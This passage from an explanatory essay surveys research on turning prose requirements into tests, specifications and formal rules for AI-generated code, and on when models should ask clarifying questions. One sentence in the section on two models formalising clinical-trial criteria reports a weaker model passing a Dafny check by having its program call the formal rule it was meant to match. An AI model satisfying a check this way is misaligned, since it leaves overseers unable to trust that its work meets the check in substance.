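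Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which models translate the prose of network standards into a formal language for message formats. A compiler then produces programs that provably follow the formal description. The system has done this for 20 formats. The proof doesn't cover the translation from prose, the step where the gaps and forks in the 5G standards arose.

### Approving tests instead of reading code

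TiCoder is a tool that asks the user about tests before it shows any code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user approves or rejects the test, and the tool discards the programs that contradict the answer.

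The score for a test is the size of the smaller group of programs divided by the size of the larger. If 10 of 20 programs return [1, 3, 4] for Lahiri's list, a test for that output scores 1, and either answer eliminates ten programs. If only one program returns it, the score is 1/19. If all 20 programs misread the prompt in the same way, as Richter and Papadakis often found, every test that would expose the error scores 0.

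Fakhoury and colleagues tried the tool on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. Each did three tasks, one with each of three assistants. In every task, the programmer had to pick the correct program from five suggestions or decide that none was correct. The first assistant showed all five. The second asked the programmer to approve or reject two tests first, and the third asked for the correct output of each test.

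| Measure | No tests | Approve or reject | Type the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. Typing an output is riskier than approving one, as shown by a task in which the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of the programmers who had to supply the answer themselves typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test with the wrong answer 3. After either mistake, the tool discards every correct program.

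The percentages are imprecise because there were only about 15 results per assistant. The researchers chose the tests in advance so that each exposed one or two of the wrong programs, so the study measures how much good tests help, not how often a model would find them.

A larger simulation used model-written tests, with the reference solution answering the questions in place of a user. Within five questions, the share of correct programs rose by about 46 percentage points, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Real users would make some mistakes that the reference solution doesn't. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on the same tool, reports that the tool needed an average of 1.7 questions on one problem set and 1.5 on the other to reach a test that matched the user's intention.

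### Postconditions written by models

A postcondition covers more inputs than a test, and a model can write one from the comments in the code. Endres and colleagues tried this on 525 historical bugs from large Java projects. GPT-4 and a smaller open model, StarChat, each wrote ten postconditions per function under two prompts. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in all the tests of the repaired function but failed in at least one test of the faulty function.

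The postconditions from both models and both prompts together caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9%. The researchers also needed the repaired function to decide which postconditions were correct, and a programmer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have it. In the best combination, a postcondition had a 73% chance of compiling and a 39% chance of passing every test on the repaired function. About a third of the postconditions therefore compiled but failed on correct code, and a programmer would have to sort these false alarms from the real bugs.

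Newer models are much better at writing formal text. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together annotated 108 of 110 Dafny programs so that the verifier could prove them, within eight attempts each. Getting a proof is no longer the main obstacle for programs of this size. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a program can pass verification against a specification that is too weak for its purpose.

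### A "strong" specification that accepted the empty list

In Lahiri's best example of this, the task is to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification requiring that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements that could break either requirement.

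The fault lies in one logical symbol. For lists a and b, GPT-4 wrote an implication where the task needs an equivalence:

- **Original:** x is in the result ⇒ x is in a and x is in b
- **Corrected:** x is in the result ⇔ x is in a and x is in b

Dijkstra and Meyer valued formal notation because it makes such slips easier to find, but somebody still has to look for them. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, automated part of the search by testing the specification itself, without any program. The method estimates two properties:

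- **Soundness.** The specification should accept the correct output of every test.
- **Completeness.** The tool changes each correct output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element. Completeness is the share of these altered outputs that the specification rejects.

One test has the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share the elements 4 and 5. The specification accepted the output [4, 5], so it was sound on this test. It rejected the altered output [6] but accepted [4] and [5], and its completeness score was 0.6.

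The score depends on which alterations the tool makes. If it had only added numbers to [4, 5], the specification would have rejected every altered list and scored a perfect 1. In three tasks, good specifications failed the soundness check because somebody had miscopied a test, in one case giving the cube of 5 as 25. Lahiri's tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, partly because Dafny has trouble evaluating some kinds of definition on concrete examples.

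Even people who write about specifications make this sort of mistake. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing, in which a program generates thousands of random inputs and checks a general property of each output. Its example for sorting checks only that neighbouring elements are in order, so a program that always returns an empty list passes too.

Tests with known answers exposed every defective specification in the study with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A few cases needed extra tests with statements that should fail, which is the idea behind Lahiri's altered outputs. But someone who knows what the user intended has to supply or approve the answers. If the user wants [2, 2] as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the corrected specification is also wrong because it allows only one 2, and no tool can discover that from the formula.

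### When two models formalise the same text

A second model might be able to do some of the user's checking. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model turned the numerical entry criteria of clinical trials into a formal rule, and another wrote a program to apply the same criteria. The Dafny verifier then checked whether the program matched the rule.

When both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, 50 of 52 pairs matched on the first attempt. This did not show that either model had understood the text, because they had almost nothing to disagree about. When each read the text for itself, two copies of GPT-4.1 mini matched on 54 of 91 documents, or 59.3%. The strongest pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, matched on only 34.4% of documents and extracted incompatible limits for the same quantity in 42.7%.

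Some of the disagreement comes from the design, because Maji told the first model to keep to the literal wording and the second to infer limits that the text only implied. The figures therefore don't measure the ambiguity of the criteria alone. In one case, a weaker model passed the check by writing a program that called the formal rule it was meant to match. The verifier was right to accept the program, since it was equivalent to the rule.

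### Formal queries that users can read

If the user is the only person who can check a formal specification, they have to be able to read it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* proposes a formal query language that looks like simple English, for people who manage computers with the automation language Ansible.

The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" has three readings in Ansible. The file could be copied within the remote machine, from the controlling machine to the remote one, or from the remote machine to the controlling one. The researchers meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code only for the second. The formal language has words for the two machines, so a query can read "copy file from remote /path/a to remote /path/b". A user who can't read Ansible code can still see where the file will go.

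The language also hides details that the user might get wrong. For example, a user can write "numpy", a Python package, in a query, and a database supplies the package's name on each operating system. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of correct programs and caught 92% of incorrect ones.

These results cover only the step from formal query to program. The researchers left translating English into formal queries for later work, and the figures don't show how often users would notice a wrong query. The approach also needs a narrow subject. An Ansible user mostly copies, installs and configures things, whereas the shop's customers could write about almost anything.

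### Bracketing a sentence between stricter and looser formulas

Sometimes no single formula matches a sentence, but two formulas can set bounds on its meaning. A reply of at most 15 words is certainly brief, and a brief reply certainly has fewer than 500 words. The shop could enforce the first limit to ensure that every reply it lets through is brief, and the designer of its chat window could rely on the second. Only the owner can decide whether a reply between the two limits, such as one of 90 words, is brief.

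Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, apply this idea to security rules at Amazon Web Services. One of their examples is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", in a setting that requires two independent layers of protection. A model proposes four formulas:

- **A:** certificates from both sides, plus a signed token
- **B:** certificates from both sides, plus an approved network address
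- **C:** certificates from both sides
- **D:** any valid credentials

A conventional program called a solver works out which formulas imply which. Here A and B each imply C, and C implies D. Two searches then look for the loosest formulas that imply the sentence and the strictest formulas that the sentence implies.

The first search starts from the strict end. When it considers moving from a formula u to a looser formula v, it asks a model only about the extra cases that v admits, v ∧ ¬u. If all of them still satisfy the sentence, v is strict enough too. In the example, this search stops at A and B, because C provides only one layer. The second search starts from the loose end and stops at C. The situations left undecided are

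C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B

They are the configurations that have certificates but neither of the two listed second layers. This formula leads to a precise question for the user: must the second layer be a token or an approved address, or would any independent layer do?

Acar and Goldweber proved that the chosen formulas are safe if the model never wrongly accepts a step. A wrong rejection only makes the bracket wider. In 20 cases that experts reviewed, the method never chose an unsafe formula. Choosing the most common candidate formula gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases, and having a model pick the most consistent candidate did so in 10%. When the same model judged each formula as a whole instead of one step at a time, the result was also unsafe in 25% of cases.

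Twenty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The method did fail on some of 152 further rules, where the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices. They examined only the cases that a model judge had flagged, so there may be more.

### Repairing the wording automatically

SpecFix does the opposite and uses programs to improve the prose. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to remove all connections "that repeat" from a list of connections in a network. The description includes a worked example in which both copies of a repeated connection disappear, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy.

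SpecFix repairs such a description as follows:

1. It samples 20 programs and groups those that behave alike.
2. It looks for groups that satisfy the worked examples in the description, and picks the largest.
3. If no group satisfies them, it corrects one of the programs until it does.
4. It asks a model for a small change to the text that favours the chosen program over the rejected ones.

In this case, SpecFix added a requirement that the program keep only connections "that appear exactly once in the input". DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the correct program every time.

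Across four models and three sets of problems, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions. The share of correct programs rose by 30.9% on the changed descriptions and by 4.09 percentage points overall. These figures imply that the share on the changed descriptions rose from about 30% to 40%, so most programs generated from them were still wrong.

The tool intervenes whenever a model's programs disagree with one another or with the examples. This can also happen because the problem is too hard, so the 43.58% is not a count of ambiguous texts. But the repairs also improved other models' results by 10.48%, so at least some of the faults were in the text.

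Most of the benefit seems to come from examples that the writer had already supplied. In an earlier version of *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, the researchers switched off parts of the tool for GPT-4o on one problem set. Making the programs agree with one another raised the success rate by only 0.9%, making them agree with the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. Without examples, such a tool can mainly make a model interpret the requirements more consistently, and that interpretation may be wrong.

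### When models ask, and what it costs

When neither the text nor the examples contain the answer, someone has to ask for it. *ClarifyCoder* (2025) reports that models typically write code even when a request is unclear, whereas experienced engineers would ask about it, and proposes training models to ask too. *Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents, divides this skill into noticing that something is missing, asking about the right thing, and using the answer. An agent that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would complete all three only about half the time.

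Newer models still often fail at the first or second step. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol failed because a task description was damaged, it had hardly ever asked for the missing information. The agents that Pu and colleagues tested tended to guess when a detail was vague.

Asking too many questions is also a problem. Jia and colleagues tried an automatic version of an existing question-asking method, with a model both asking and answering the questions. For one request about swapping upper and lower case and replacing vowels, the model asked five questions. Four made no difference to the program, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. The success rate fell from 10% to zero. On one problem set, the added clarifications made the descriptions almost seven times as long.

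A question is worth asking if the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time lost to the mistake, exceeds the time needed to answer the question. If a programmer loses ten minutes to a mistake and takes half a minute to answer a question, the question is worth asking when the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If only one question in five is useful, the programmer answers five questions for each useful one, and the threshold rises to 25%. A model that doesn't detect the second reading of a prompt will estimate the chance of a mistake as near zero and generate no questions.

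A further difficulty for the shop's assistant is that the owner, the only person who knows what she meant by "rarely offer refunds", isn't in the conversation. The assistant can ask the customer whether the kettle still leaks, but it can't sensibly ask them how generous the shop intends to be, so questions about the prompt have to reach the owner before customers start writing.

### What code can enforce

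Some of the owner's requirements don't need to depend on the model's interpretation, because ordinary software can check permissions, formats and tool calls (the model's requests to operate other software).

| Requirement | What code can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves refunds above £50 | Block any larger payment without an approval | The assistant promises the customer the money anyway |
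| The first line is REFUND or NO REFUND | Prevent any other first line | The assistant picks the wrong one |
| At most 60 words | Count the words and request a new reply | The reply leaves out what the customer needed |
| Be polite | Search for a list of rude words | The reply is sarcastic |

Code can enforce a format while the model is still writing. In constrained decoding, a program removes every token that would break the rules before the software draws the next one. *The Specification Spectrum* describes this as a way to keep generated code well formed. The method guarantees the right form, but the content can be worse. Suppose the limit on refunds is 50 and a model that writes numbers one digit at a time would have written 200. The filter may block the last zero and leave a refund of 20.

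The last column of the table matters most for tone, relevance and harm. A program can count words or compare numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether a reply answers the customer's real question. Whether advice is harmful may depend on who receives it and what they do next, which often can't be determined from the text.

Worked examples can partly fill this gap. The owner could add three replies to angry customers that she considers polite, which conveys more than the word "polite" does. In the experiments by Akli and colleagues, examples often let models recover a requirement that the description had lost. But an example covers only one case, and the model has to generalise from it. Given the prompt about repeated connections, DeepSeek-V3 failed even on the example in the prompt.

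A model judge, by contrast, can read every reply, including replies to messages that nobody foresaw, but it applies an imprecise standard and sometimes makes mistakes. Akli and colleagues used a judge to check their altered prompts. Three people who reviewed 100 of these prompts agreed with the judge on 97% of verdicts about whether an alteration followed the rules, but on only 86% about whether the text sounded natural. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, which would be high because most of the texts passed. The gap still suggests that a judge is more reliable when the criterion is explicit.

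The owner could use examples to test the judge as well as to guide the assistant. If she labelled 100 past replies as polite or rude, she could see where the judge's labels differed from hers, and repeat the comparison whenever she changed either model. She would need to include enough rude replies, because if only two were rude, a judge that labelled every reply polite would still match her labels 98% of the time.
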